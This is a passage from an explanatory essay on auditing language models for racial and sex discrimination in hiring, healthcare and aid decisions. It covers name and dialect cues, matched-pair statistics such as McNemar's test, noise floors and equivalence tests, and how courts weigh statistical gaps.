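If an audit finds no gap, the model may treat Black and white users alike, or it may never have taken the cue as a sign of race. To distinguish these possibilities, Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. The table gives the share of Black-cued prompts that each model classified as Black.

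| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that the user is Black | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| First name, across three lists | 4.7–11.2% | 0.0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversations, across two collections | 0.1–1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

A weak cue dilutes whatever discrimination exists. If a model reacts only when it registers the cue,

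measured gap = share of prompts in which the cue registers × penalty when it does

Suppose GPT-5.2 deducted six points from every applicant it classified as Black. Stating race explicitly would produce a gap of 6.0 points. Using names instead would produce a gap of 2.1 points with the most effective list and about half a point with the least effective. An auditor could easily report the half-point gap as no discrimination. Detecting a gap one-tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many runs.

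The salary results fit this account. GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,240 more when it classified the user as Black than as white, after allowing for the cue and for how simply the prompt was written. The cue made a difference of only about $240. An audit that relied on names would have understated this preference for Black users.

Still, an auditor should not divide a measured gap by the recognition rate and call the result the true penalty, because a model can respond to a cue without being able to name what the cue signals. OLMo 2 never classified a writer as Black on the basis of dialect, yet it recommended salaries about 8 percent lower when the question was in African American Vernacular English. The researchers treat the classifications as a rough measure of behavior, not of what happens inside the model.

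Recognition also depends on the format. Models usually recognized the intended race and gender in the Texas job applications that Gaebler and colleagues altered, but a full name on a résumé may be a stronger cue than a first name in a line of saved memory. An auditor who finds no gap should therefore report how often the model recognized the intended race or gender in her own prompts. She should also run a version that states the applicant's race outright. If a gap appears only in that version, the original names were probably too weak a cue. However, few real résumés state race, and the model may be reacting to the statement itself.

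### Dialect

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models similar content in African American English and in standard American English, then asked for judgments about the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical criminal cases more often convicted them and sentenced them to death. The models' stereotypes were much more favorable when the researchers named the racial group outright, so an audit that stated race explicitly would have missed this prejudice.

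Tonneau and colleagues, who include Hofmann, confirmed that dialect affects models differently from other cues. In six of the nine combinations, dialect led to a different conclusion about race from the majority conclusion. But it did not always work against the speaker. OLMo 2 recommended lower salaries to dialect speakers, but was more likely to answer yes when they asked whether to seek care or whether someone had broken the law. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, which reported that models discriminate against speakers of German dialects too.

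A dialect pair is harder to interpret than a name pair because translating a request into dialect changes all of its wording. The dialect versions scored lower on a standard measure of reading level, and reading level predicted the models' answers in eight of the nine combinations. The comparison versions were in standard English, which people of every race write. A defendant could plausibly argue that the model had reacted to informal writing. An auditor could test that explanation by adding a version in informal English with no features of the dialect. In hiring, dialect matters most where software scores interview transcripts or written answers, because few people write a résumé in dialect.

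### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist at Yale, argues that no experiment can change race and nothing else, even with better names and more cues. On her account, slavery, segregation and other practices created racial categories and gave them meaning, so race is not a physical detail like freckles. Those meanings affect how people interpret everything else about a person. If so, two applicants with the same credentials differ in more than race, because their credentials mean different things.

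Her example is a high-school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, so an employer may value the same diploma less when the applicant is Black. The researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school, but that suggests an unusual history and may prompt other assumptions, so no choice is neutral. For sex, she imagines a man and a woman applying for a job with identical résumés and wearing identical skirts. Whether rejecting the man is discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect men and women to wear.

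Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to software. They say that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. This is a problem for the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which counts a decision as fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. If a woman had been a man, she might have had a different career, so it is not obvious which résumé to use in the comparison. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly warns that such tests may rest on an incoherent idea of what race is.

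The objection matters in practice for the invented pair. Suppose Jalen Washington is a real applicant with a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution. An auditor who changes only the name creates a Greg Baker who went to Howard, and a model may assign that combination a low probability. If she also changes the university, she changes a credential. Either choice is defensible, but she has to explain it rather than just call the two résumés "otherwise identical."

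Sex raises the same difficulty. A résumé listing two years of parental leave is more typical for Emily than for Greg. If the scorer deducts five points from Emily and two from Greg, the pair reveals unequal treatment. The pair would not reveal an equal deduction, just as with employment gaps.

Kohler-Hausmann still thinks audits can be good evidence of discrimination. In her view, a gap in how Greg and Jalen are treated is persuasive because most people agree that applicants with those qualifications deserve the same treatment whatever their race. She rejects the reason researchers usually give, that the auditor has isolated race.

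### The reply from perception

The usual reply is that the relevant experiment changes what the decision-maker perceives, so nobody has to change an applicant's race. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* attributes this argument to Greiner and Rubin (2011). It fits the way courts describe disparate treatment. According to a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World, the question in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* is whether the employer would have done the same to an employee of a different race if "everything else had been the same." On this view, the court needs to know whether the scorer treated Jalen Washington worse because of a trait his name conveyed, and it can answer that without a theory of race.

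The reply also resolves part of the problem with class. If the scorer infers that Jalen is poor because it associates his name with Black people, that inference is a racial stereotype, and the points he loses count as discrimination. But race may not be the reason if the scorer would infer the same about a white applicant called Irvin.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that perceiving race involves more than noticing a label. They rewrite the standard formula to make the point. Researchers usually define the effect of race as the average difference

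Y(race = Black, record = x) − Y(race = white, record = x)

where Y is the decision and x is the same record in both cases. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the record should not be the same symbol on both sides, because the decision-maker sees a Black person's record or a white person's record. Their example is a prosecutor who reads that two people were arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The shared location makes the Black defendant seem typical and the white one out of place.

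If assumptions about class are part of how people perceive race, an auditor who uses pretesting to pick Black and white names of equal perceived class removes some of the discrimination she wanted to measure. If she doesn't match the names on class, she may count a reaction to class that has nothing to do with race as racial discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say researchers have to decide which differences to equalize by asking what treatment would be fair, and should state that judgment openly.

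In court, the law already settles much of that judgment. Title VII entitles an applicant to an evaluation that does not depend on race, and *Manhart* rejected even accurate group averages as an excuse. The philosophical objection is therefore a poor reason to exclude a résumé pair, but a better reason to cross-examine an auditor who claims to have measured "the effect of race."

The reply from perception has a separate weakness when the decision-maker is software. A rental agent who sees a tester forms some belief about her race, but OLMo 2 changed its salary advice without classifying anyone as Black, so it is unclear what perception, if any, was involved. The auditor can still show that the output depended on the cue, but then needs evidence about who uses that name or dialect to connect the result to race.

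### Race as a bundle of elements

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offered another answer in 2016. According to *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, they treat race as a cluster of components and let researchers manipulate those instead of race as a whole. On a résumé, the components could include the name, the college and the neighborhood.

Suppose that changing Greg Baker to Jalen Washington lowers an applicant's score by six points, changing a state university to Howard lowers it by two, and making both changes lowers it by eleven. If the effects added up, the total would be eight. The change to Howard lowers the score more when the applicant's name is Jalen, which is the kind of dependence that Kohler-Hausmann describes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object even to calling this an interaction, because they don't think the college has a meaning separate from the applicant's race.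 The auditor can report the extra three points without settling that dispute.

This approach best explains the results from Tonneau and colleagues. If names and dialect are different components, a model can favor one and penalize the other without contradiction. The researchers reach a similar conclusion and recommend reporting each cue separately, with the range across cues, instead of one pooled figure. The drawback is that the legal question is about race, and a list of effects for separate components does not by itself show that any of them is racial.

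### What the auditor has to show about the cue

The three views call for different evidence about the same pair.

| View | What the auditor has to show | For Greg Baker and Jalen Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Race as a perceived trait | The cue signals race, and its other associations do not explain the gap | The share of people and model runs that read each name as intended, and scores for white names of similar class, age and rarity |
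| Race as a bundle | Which components she changed, and their effects separately and together | Scores for the name, college and neighborhood, with no claim about race as a whole |
| Race as a social category | What the cue implies about the rest of the application, and why the two applicants deserve equal treatment | Why she kept or changed Howard, and why this experience should earn the same score under either name |

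The first row should be the minimum for a court, because it corresponds most closely to the legal question. An auditor can easily meet it with published name ratings and a few hundred extra model runs. A complaint could reasonably rely on one pretested pair of full names. By trial, an auditor who wants to generalize beyond the name Jalen Washington should have several names per group and at least one cue that is not a name, preferably one that the employer's real applicants would include.

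## How large a difference must be to count

Even if an auditor has chosen her names well, a scorer may accept Greg Baker and reject Jalen Washington by chance. To judge whether a gap is real, a court needs to know in how many pairs the scorer rejected only Jalen, in how many it rejected only Greg, and how often its answer changes when the same prompt is run again.

### Gross and net measures

Housing researchers summarize paired tests in two ways. The gross measure is the share of pairs in which the agent treated the white tester better. The net measure subtracts the share in which the agent treated the minority tester better.

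The two can be far apart, as they were in HUD's 2012 study, which Turner, Santos and colleagues describe in *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (2013). The overall figures below come from Oh and Yinger. The figures on the number of units come from *Minority Renters Face Discrimination in Housing Search* (2013), a summary by NLIHC, a housing advocacy group.

| Black-white tests, 2012 | White tester favored (gross) | Black tester favored | Net gap |
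|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals, overall treatment | 28.4% | 19.6% | 8.8 points |
| Rentals, told about more units | 27.5% | 18.5% | 9.0 points |
| Rentals, shown more units | 16.9% | 14.1% | 2.8 points |
| Sales, overall treatment | 40.7% | 30.9% | 9.8 points |

The gross measure includes chance differences, such as when another renter takes an apartment between the two visits. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* points out that the gross measure could be quite large even if no agent discriminated. Turner and colleagues emphasized it less than earlier national studies had, because 25 years of analysis suggested that it picks up many random differences.

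The net measure can instead understate discrimination. Suppose 10 percent of agents hide apartments from Black testers, and another 10 percent keep white testers away from apartments in Black neighborhoods. Both groups are discriminating, but the net gap is zero. Turner and colleagues therefore call the net measure a conservative lower bound.

The difference matters in court because a lawyer usually has a few pairs rather than a national sample. In 5 percent of the Black-white rental tests in 2012, the agent told only the white tester that the advertised unit was available. Agents told only the Black tester about as often, so the net gap was zero. A lawyer could therefore have a discordant pair from a market with no measurable net discrimination of that kind.

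The three-person testing teams that HUD sent out in 2000 allow a better correction. Ross explains that researchers can subtract how often one white tester did better than the other. An auditor of a language model can do the same by adding a second white name to every pair.

### McNemar's test

The net measure gives the size of a gap but not how easily chance could have produced it. McNemar's test, the standard test for matched yes-or-no outcomes, assesses this using only the discordant pairs.

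Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs. The scorer advances only the white applicant in 60 and only the Black applicant in 40, and treats the two alike in the other 900. The net gap is 2 points. If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b pairs favoring only the white applicant and c favoring only the Black applicant, the statistic is

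(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 5 percent of the time, and that probability is the result's p-value. We can get the same value from coin tosses. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, we expect 50 heads with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 heads is two standard deviations above that, and squaring two gives the value of four.

The amount of disagreement matters as much as the gap. If the counts were 310 and 290, the net gap would still be 2 points, but the statistic would be 400/600, or 0.67. Chance would produce a value at least that large about 41 percent of the time.

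Many analysts subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, because pairs come in whole numbers. In the first example, this correction lowers the statistic to 3.61 and raises the p-value from 0.046 to 0.057. That moves the result across the customary 5 percent threshold, which is a good reason for a judge not to decide a case on that threshold alone. The choice of test matters more than this correction. Peterman's chi-square test in the Florissant case treated the two visits in a pair as unrelated.

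### McNemar's test on fourteen models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on a much larger scale. For each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs, they invented four pairs of applicants, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Fourteen models each judged all 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone screen. The table shows the calculation for four of the models, including the researchers' subtraction of 1.

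| Model | Only white applicant advanced | Only Black applicant advanced | Net gap (white minus Black) | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points | 185.6 | Below 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 points | 4.1 | 0.04 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 points | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 points | 46.8 | Below 0.001 |

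GPT-oss-120b advanced only the white applicant almost as many times as it advanced only the Black applicant, or vice versa. Counting only the pairs that hurt Black applicants would still make it look more biased than GPT-3.5-turbo, because it had more of those pairs. Gemma's gap is less than twice Gemini's, but the evidence for it is far stronger because Gemma treated the two applicants in a pair differently much less often.

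GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favored white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names by a statistically significant margin and four showed no clear gap. The researchers describe a reversal between generations of models, but one model is weak evidence about 2023 models in general. After *Ames*, a gap in either direction could support a claim.

Gao and colleagues set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so in principle the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Yet changing the name changed GPT-oss-120b's decision in about 12 percent of pairs, with almost no net advantage to either race. Some applications may have been so close to the decision threshold that any new name would change the result, or the model may have given different answers to identical prompts. An auditor can separate these explanations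 by rerunning each prompt unchanged and by swapping one white name for another, but Gao and colleagues report neither check.

### How often a model changes its own answer

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor of a clinical agent, a system in which a model works through a patient's case in steps and chooses what to do. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing anything. Each run produced six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so there were 16 × 6 × 45 = 4,320 comparisons. The two decisions differed in 374 of them, or 8.7 percent.

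The rate was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for urging caution about a controlled drug. The researchers had given the model no criteria for urging caution, so the vagueness of the question may explain part of the instability. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, and neither model size nor vendor predicted it. An auditor therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured for one question applies to another model, or even to a different question put to the same model.

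Suppose a résumé scorer ignores race but has a noise floor of 8.7 percent, meaning that it treats the two applicants in a pair differently by chance 8.7 percent of the time. About half of those disagreements, or 4.35 percent of pairs, will favor only the white applicant. An auditor who tries 20 different résumés, once under each name, then has a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.9565²⁰) of finding at least one such pair, so presenting that pair alone in court would prove very little.

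However, the average is a poor guide to any one application. In the clinical study, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same way in all ten runs, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. The auditor should therefore rerun the application in dispute. If the scorer returns yes in all ten runs under the name Greg and no in all ten under Jalen, chance is a very poor explanation, because a split that clean would occur about once in 92,000 tries if the name were irrelevant. If it returns yes six times for Greg and four times for Jalen, the original pair was nearly worthless as evidence.

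### Why a flip rate can hide discrimination

Auditors often report a flip rate, meaning how often the decision changes when the identity changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show algebraically that a flip rate no higher than a model's noise floor does not establish that the model is fair.

Say that a scorer advances an application 50 percent of the time under Greg's name and 40 percent of the time under Jalen's. One run under each name will disagree with probability

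0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50

Two runs as Greg disagree with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and two runs as Jalen with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the average noise floor is 0.49. A penalty of 10 percentage points has raised the flip rate by only one point. In general,

flip rate = average noise floor + (difference in probability)²

The net measure avoids this weakness. Greg alone advances in 30 percent of pairs and Jalen alone in 20 percent, so the net gap is the full 10 points. The net measure can still miss penalties that cancel out across applications, which is a reason to examine jobs separately.

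The clinical researchers nearly made the opposite mistake in a small pilot. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original description changed 5. They later discovered that one step of the original prompt had different wording, so neither count is reliable. Even so, they point out that without the repeat, the 6 changes would have looked like a first finding of bias.

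Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always make a model's answers consistent. It did for three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model they reached through an outside provider still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3 percent of comparisons. A temperature of zero can also exaggerate a gap. If a scorer has a 51 percent chance of accepting Greg and a 49 percent chance of accepting Jalen, at temperature zero it may always accept Greg and never Jalen. The auditor should use whatever setting the employer uses.

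### Why 5,400 prompts may amount to 36 observations

Facchini made 5,400 calls in each run of the startup audit but used only 36 founder names. Each name kept the same gender and origin throughout, so comparing men with women meant comparing one set of names with another. Facchini therefore based the tests on the 36 names rather than the 5,400 answers.

If an audit has n answers, m of them for each name, and answers for the same name have a correlation of ρ, the audit is worth roughly

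n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Facchini's design has 150 answers per name. With an invented correlation of only 0.05, the 5,400 answers are worth about 640. Ten times as many prompts with the same names would raise that to only about 710, so the money would be better spent on new names.

Researchers who test human employers make the same adjustment, because callbacks from the same vacancy tend to be correlated. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) calculated that it needed 10,612 applications after this adjustment, and it sent 36,880. Gao and colleagues adjusted for using four pairs per job posting, and none of their main conclusions changed. They did not adjust for reusing names from published lists, so their margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow for conclusions about Black and white names in general.

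A single name can create a pattern that looks like a group difference. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10, using two names for each combination of race and sex. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, but almost all the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. The model rated the other groups 0.13 points above Greg Baker but only 0.01 points above Todd Walsh.

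The number of cases can limit the strength of the evidence more than the number of names does. This first study used six medical cases, which the researchers turned into 30 or 60 pairs for each comparison. If the name had no effect, all six cases would still lean the same way by chance 2 times in 2⁶ = 64, or 3.1 percent of the time. Six cases can't provide stronger evidence than that, however many times the auditor repeats them.

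### When an audit makes hundreds of comparisons

The more tests an audit runs, the more false alarms it is likely to produce. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For the 14 models Gao and colleagues tested, that gives 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. Two models then lose their significant results: Grok 4.1 Fast, with a p-value of 0.019, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with one of 0.041.

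Young and Matthews faced a larger version of this problem in their second study. They ran 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with step-by-step reasoning on or off. The models answered the original six cases, and most also answered 50 cases written by a clinician. For each configuration, the researchers compared seven combinations of race and sex with a white man on pain ratings and opioid decisions, for a total of 1,386 comparisons. Of these, 25 had p-values below 0.05. None remained significant after the researchers controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as real.

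A narrower correction treated the seven comparisons for each configuration, type of cue and outcome as a separate family. Six differences then remained statistically significant, all in favor of Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning on, offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The same data therefore yield six significant differences or none, depending on which tests the analyst groups together.

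The set of tests included in a correction for multiple comparisons should depend on the audit's purpose. A regulator that screens 24 products to choose one to investigate should correct for all 24, since the product it picks may have shown a large difference by chance. A plaintiff suing over one product should not have to correct for someone else's tests of the other 23, but she should have to correct for every job, group and wording that she tried on that product herself.

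Writing down the main comparison in advance prevents an auditor from choosing it after seeing the results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) named the result for Black job applicants as its key test before data collection. Young and Matthews did not register a plan, and they finalized their first study's hypotheses after seeing its results. They describe their analyses as exploratory.

### What a finding of no difference proves

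No difference was statistically significant after correction in Young and Matthews' first study either, but that study could have missed a large one. When they treated the six cases as the sample, the 95 percent confidence intervals for strong-opioid recommendations extended as far as 25 percentage points below the white man's rate and 20 points above it. A model that recommended strong opioids to Black patients at a rate 20 percentage points lower could have produced these results, so a vendor who cited them as proof of equal treatment would be badly overstating them.

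To show that a difference is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. She chooses a margin, the largest difference she would consider unimportant, and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, a 90 percent confidence interval has to fall inside the margin. An imprecise audit fails because its interval is too wide, whereas in an ordinary significance test imprecision makes it easier to report no difference.

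Young and Matthews used a margin of one point for pain ratings and 10 percentage points for opioid decisions. All the differences in pain ratings passed, and on the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 were within a quarter of a point. None of the four models in the first study passed the test for opioid decisions. In the second study, 229 of 238 differences in whether the model offered an opioid passed, but only 170 would have passed with a margin of 5 percentage points.

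The auditor has to justify the margin because the conclusion depends on it. The one-point margin is half the change in pain that doctors consider clinically important, and the researchers call it generous for a question about bias. In hiring, an auditor could relate the margin to the employer's cut-off for interviews. If many applicants score between 78 and 82 and the cut-off is 80, even a one-point penalty will keep some of them from getting interviews. Title VII has no allowance for small racial penalties, so passing an equivalence test can't be a safe harbor, though a court can learn from the result how large a penalty the audit could have overlooked.

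A model can also pass an audit because the test cases leave little room for a difference to appear. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician's cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so they could hardly have offered one more often to anyone else. A scorer that accepts every résumé in an audit will also look fair, so auditors should include applications near the cut-off.

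Before running an audit, the auditor can calculate the smallest gap it is likely to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap at the 5 percent threshold, Young and Matthews use

smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and n is the number of independent pairs. In the invented audit with 60 and 40 discordant pairs, s is about 0.32 and n is 1,000, so the smallest detectable gap is 2.8 points. That audit would miss a real 2-point gap about half the time. Detecting one reliably would take about 1,950 pairs, or more if they shared a few names. An auditor can confirm the calculation with a planted control.

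The noise floor and the effect of changing the patient should also be measured under the same conditions. Young and Matthews matched their pairs on the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. One model, Ministral 3, changed its opioid decision in 16.0 percent of reruns with a new seed, but in only 8.6 percent of pairs when the name changed and the seed stayed the same. Changing the patient seemed to matter less than rerunning the same prompt because only the reruns included variation from the seed. When the researchers used different seeds for both comparisons, changing the patient altered 18.9 percent of decisions, slightly more than the 16.0 percent noise floor.

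### The two-or-three-standard-deviations rule

American courts have their own rule of thumb for chance, which comes from a case about juries. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the grand juries of Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 percent of the population but 39 percent of the people summoned over 11 years. Of 870 people summoned, random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, and the county had summoned 339. The standard deviation is

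√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

so the shortfall of 349 was about 29 standard deviations. The Court explained in a footnote that, in samples this large, a social scientist would doubt that selection was random if the difference exceeded "two or three standard deviations."

Later that year the Court used the same method for hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. The district, in the suburbs of St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. Compared with all teachers in the area, 15.4 percent of whom were Black, the district would have been expected to hire about 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. With the city of St. Louis left out, the figure was 5.7 percent, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which comparison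 was right.

Matched pairs avoid most of that dispute because the auditor doesn't need to estimate who was qualified. If the name is irrelevant, discordant pairs should split evenly. The square root of the McNemar statistic, calculated without subtracting 1, is the number of standard deviations from an even split. It is exactly 2.0 for the invented audit, about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13.7 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

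The rule of "two or three standard deviations" covers very different levels of doubt. Chance produces a difference of at least two standard deviations about 5 percent of the time, and of at least three about 0.3 percent of the time. The rule also works poorly with small samples. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), another jury case, the Fourth Circuit found that a single year's figures were too small a sample to support even a marginal inference of discrimination, so it looked at seven years instead.

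A judge should not treat two standard deviations as the standard of proof. A gap of that size has a p-value of about 0.05, which means that a fair scorer would produce a gap at least that large about 5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the employer discriminated. An audit that finds a gap of 1.8 standard deviations can still help prove a claim alongside other evidence.

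### When a real gap may be too small to matter

With enough pairs, almost any gap will exceed two standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap did, though it was only about a third of a percentage point. Lawyers use the term practical significance for whether a difference is large enough to matter, in addition to being real. The earlier jury cases that the Court cited in *Castaneda* involved gaps of roughly 15 to 23 points, while the largest racial gap among Gao and colleagues' 14 models was 3 points.

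Whether a difference looks large can depend on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 91 percent of all applicants, so its impact ratio for Black names was about 0.98, far above the four-fifths line. But it rejected about 10 percent of applicants with Black names and 8 percent of those with white names, which makes the rejection rate about a quarter higher for Black names. Gao and colleagues' counts imply roughly 2,400 rejections of applicants with Black names. In 953 of these, or about 40 percent, the model accepted the identical application under a white name. Some of those reversals came from quirks of particular names, since in 443 pairs the model rejected only the application with the white name, but a rejected applicant would still have good reason to ask for a rerun.

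At least one appeals court has counted a small gap of this kind. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 98 percent of Black police officers passed a drug test, and an even higher share of white officers did. The First Circuit held that the statistically significant difference was enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim, without proof of practical significance.

In a disparate-treatment case, the size of the penalty matters mainly for how it affected the applicant's outcome. The six-point penalty drops Jalen Washington below the cut-off, but it wouldn't have changed his outcome if he had otherwise scored 95. An average gap across thousands of applicants can't show whether the penalty changed the outcome for him.

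### How many applications identify one employer

Most of these benchmarks concern a group of decisions by one defendant. Testing a human employer is harder because an investigator can send only a few applications before raising suspicion. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, asked how much those few applications can prove.

Kline and Walters reanalyzed an experiment in which other researchers sent four applications to each of 2,305 jobs, usually with a mix of Black and white names. Suppose an employer calls back both white applicants and neither Black applicant. An employer choosing two of the four at random would do this one time in six, so the pattern looks like weak evidence. But it was much more common across the experiment than random choice would produce. They calculated that employers were discriminating in at least 85 percent of the jobs with this pattern.

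They think four applications per job are still too few to identify discriminating employers reliably, and that ten would work better. They estimated that about 17 percent of the jobs discriminated by race. With ten applications per job, a regulator could correctly identify 7 to 10 percent of those while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2 percent of the fair ones. Out of 1,000 jobs, it would catch about 12 to 17 of the 170 that discriminate and wrongly flag at most one or two of the other 830. The regulator would have good grounds to investigate the jobs it flagged, but it would miss at least nine out of ten that discriminate, so not being flagged would not show that a job was fair.

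Part of the 85 percent comes from the behavior of other employers. If nobody in the market discriminated, the same four callbacks would be a coincidence. A regulator can reasonably use that background to choose whom to investigate, but a defendant at trial can fairly object that its competitors' conduct is being held against it.

An auditor with access to a résumé scorer can measure the gap from that scorer's answers alone if she varies the names and applications enough. Kline and Walters expect that hundreds of applications would overwhelm an employer filling one job, but software can score thousands.

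## Whether the form of the question produces the result

An audit can use well-chosen names and enough pairs to rule out chance, and still produce a result that holds only for the form of question it used. The auditor can ask a model to score one résumé at a time, answer yes or no, or choose between résumés from Greg Baker and Jalen Washington. Similar audits have found bias against minority applicants, bias in their favor, or no bias. Researchers disagree about how much the form of the question explains these differences.

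*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of language models. Two found that models favored women and minorities, four found the reverse, and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed audits (Nghiem et al., 2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B favored women when choosing among job candidates but suggested lower salaries for women when considering each candidate alone.

The age of the models explains part of the conflict. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favored white names. It also favored men, by 1.9 percentage points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favored women, by up to 5.8 points. Two of the four audits that found bias against minorities tested only GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 rated minority applicants higher in Gaebler and colleagues' Texas audit, so model age doesn't explain the whole conflict.

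### The same models, rating and ranking

Lukk tested 14 models on requests for help with medical bills, rent or education costs, using names to signal race and sex. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5. They also ranked requests in groups of two to five and divided $10,000 among the requests in each group.

| Claimants compared with white claimants | Rated alone, 1 to 5 | Ranked in a group |
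|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 places lower, within the margin of error |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 places lower |

Only the result for Asian claimants clearly reversed, and the penalty was small, equivalent to dropping one place in about 15 rankings. The reversal could come from the switch to ranking or from showing the requests together, because models rated requests alone and ranked them in groups but never rated several side by side. The reversal also doesn't explain much of the conflict among the earlier audits, because all six that found bias in a single direction had shown the model one person at a time.

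How the models divided the money depended heavily on how obvious the test was. When the requests in a group were identical except for the names, the typical model split the $10,000 equally every time. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each person in a group a different story and rotating the names among the stories. The typical model split the money equally in only 2 percent of the disguised groups that varied race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

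This comparison may overstate the effect of the disguise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation alone would produce a positive figure. That variation is absent when models split equally but can be large when they decide about different stories. Running disguised groups in which every name signals the same race would show how much of the $121 is noise.

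The reason for the hardship mattered more than the name. People whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choice had caused it. If an audit accidentally gives one racial group slightly worse stories, auditors could easily mistake the effect of the stories for racial bias.

### A larger test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. In each field, they put 40 different names on each of 12 profiles. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked them in groups of four, with ties allowed.

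The researchers compared three minority groups with white applicants, and women with men, in each of three fields and three formats. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Their main test was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

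The results are more informative when separated by format. Black applicants' hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', about half of Lukk's 0.09, and the difference in lending ratings was almost the same. A small advantage in ratings may well be real, since both intervals excluded zero before correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the shortlisting rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

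The first estimate from the hiring rankings was too imprecise, so the researchers ran 3,000 more groups, and they disclosed that they decided to do so after seeing that estimate. An equivalence test then ruled out a Black-white gap larger than 0.052 places, which is less than the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants. In lending and triage, the rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.13 and 0.23 places, respectively, so they could have missed a penalty the size of the one Lukk found.

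Two differences between the studies might explain why the reversal did not appear. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, whereas they describe earlier ranking audits as forcing an order. The studies also used different aid requests. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original requests through their five models, both gaps were in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

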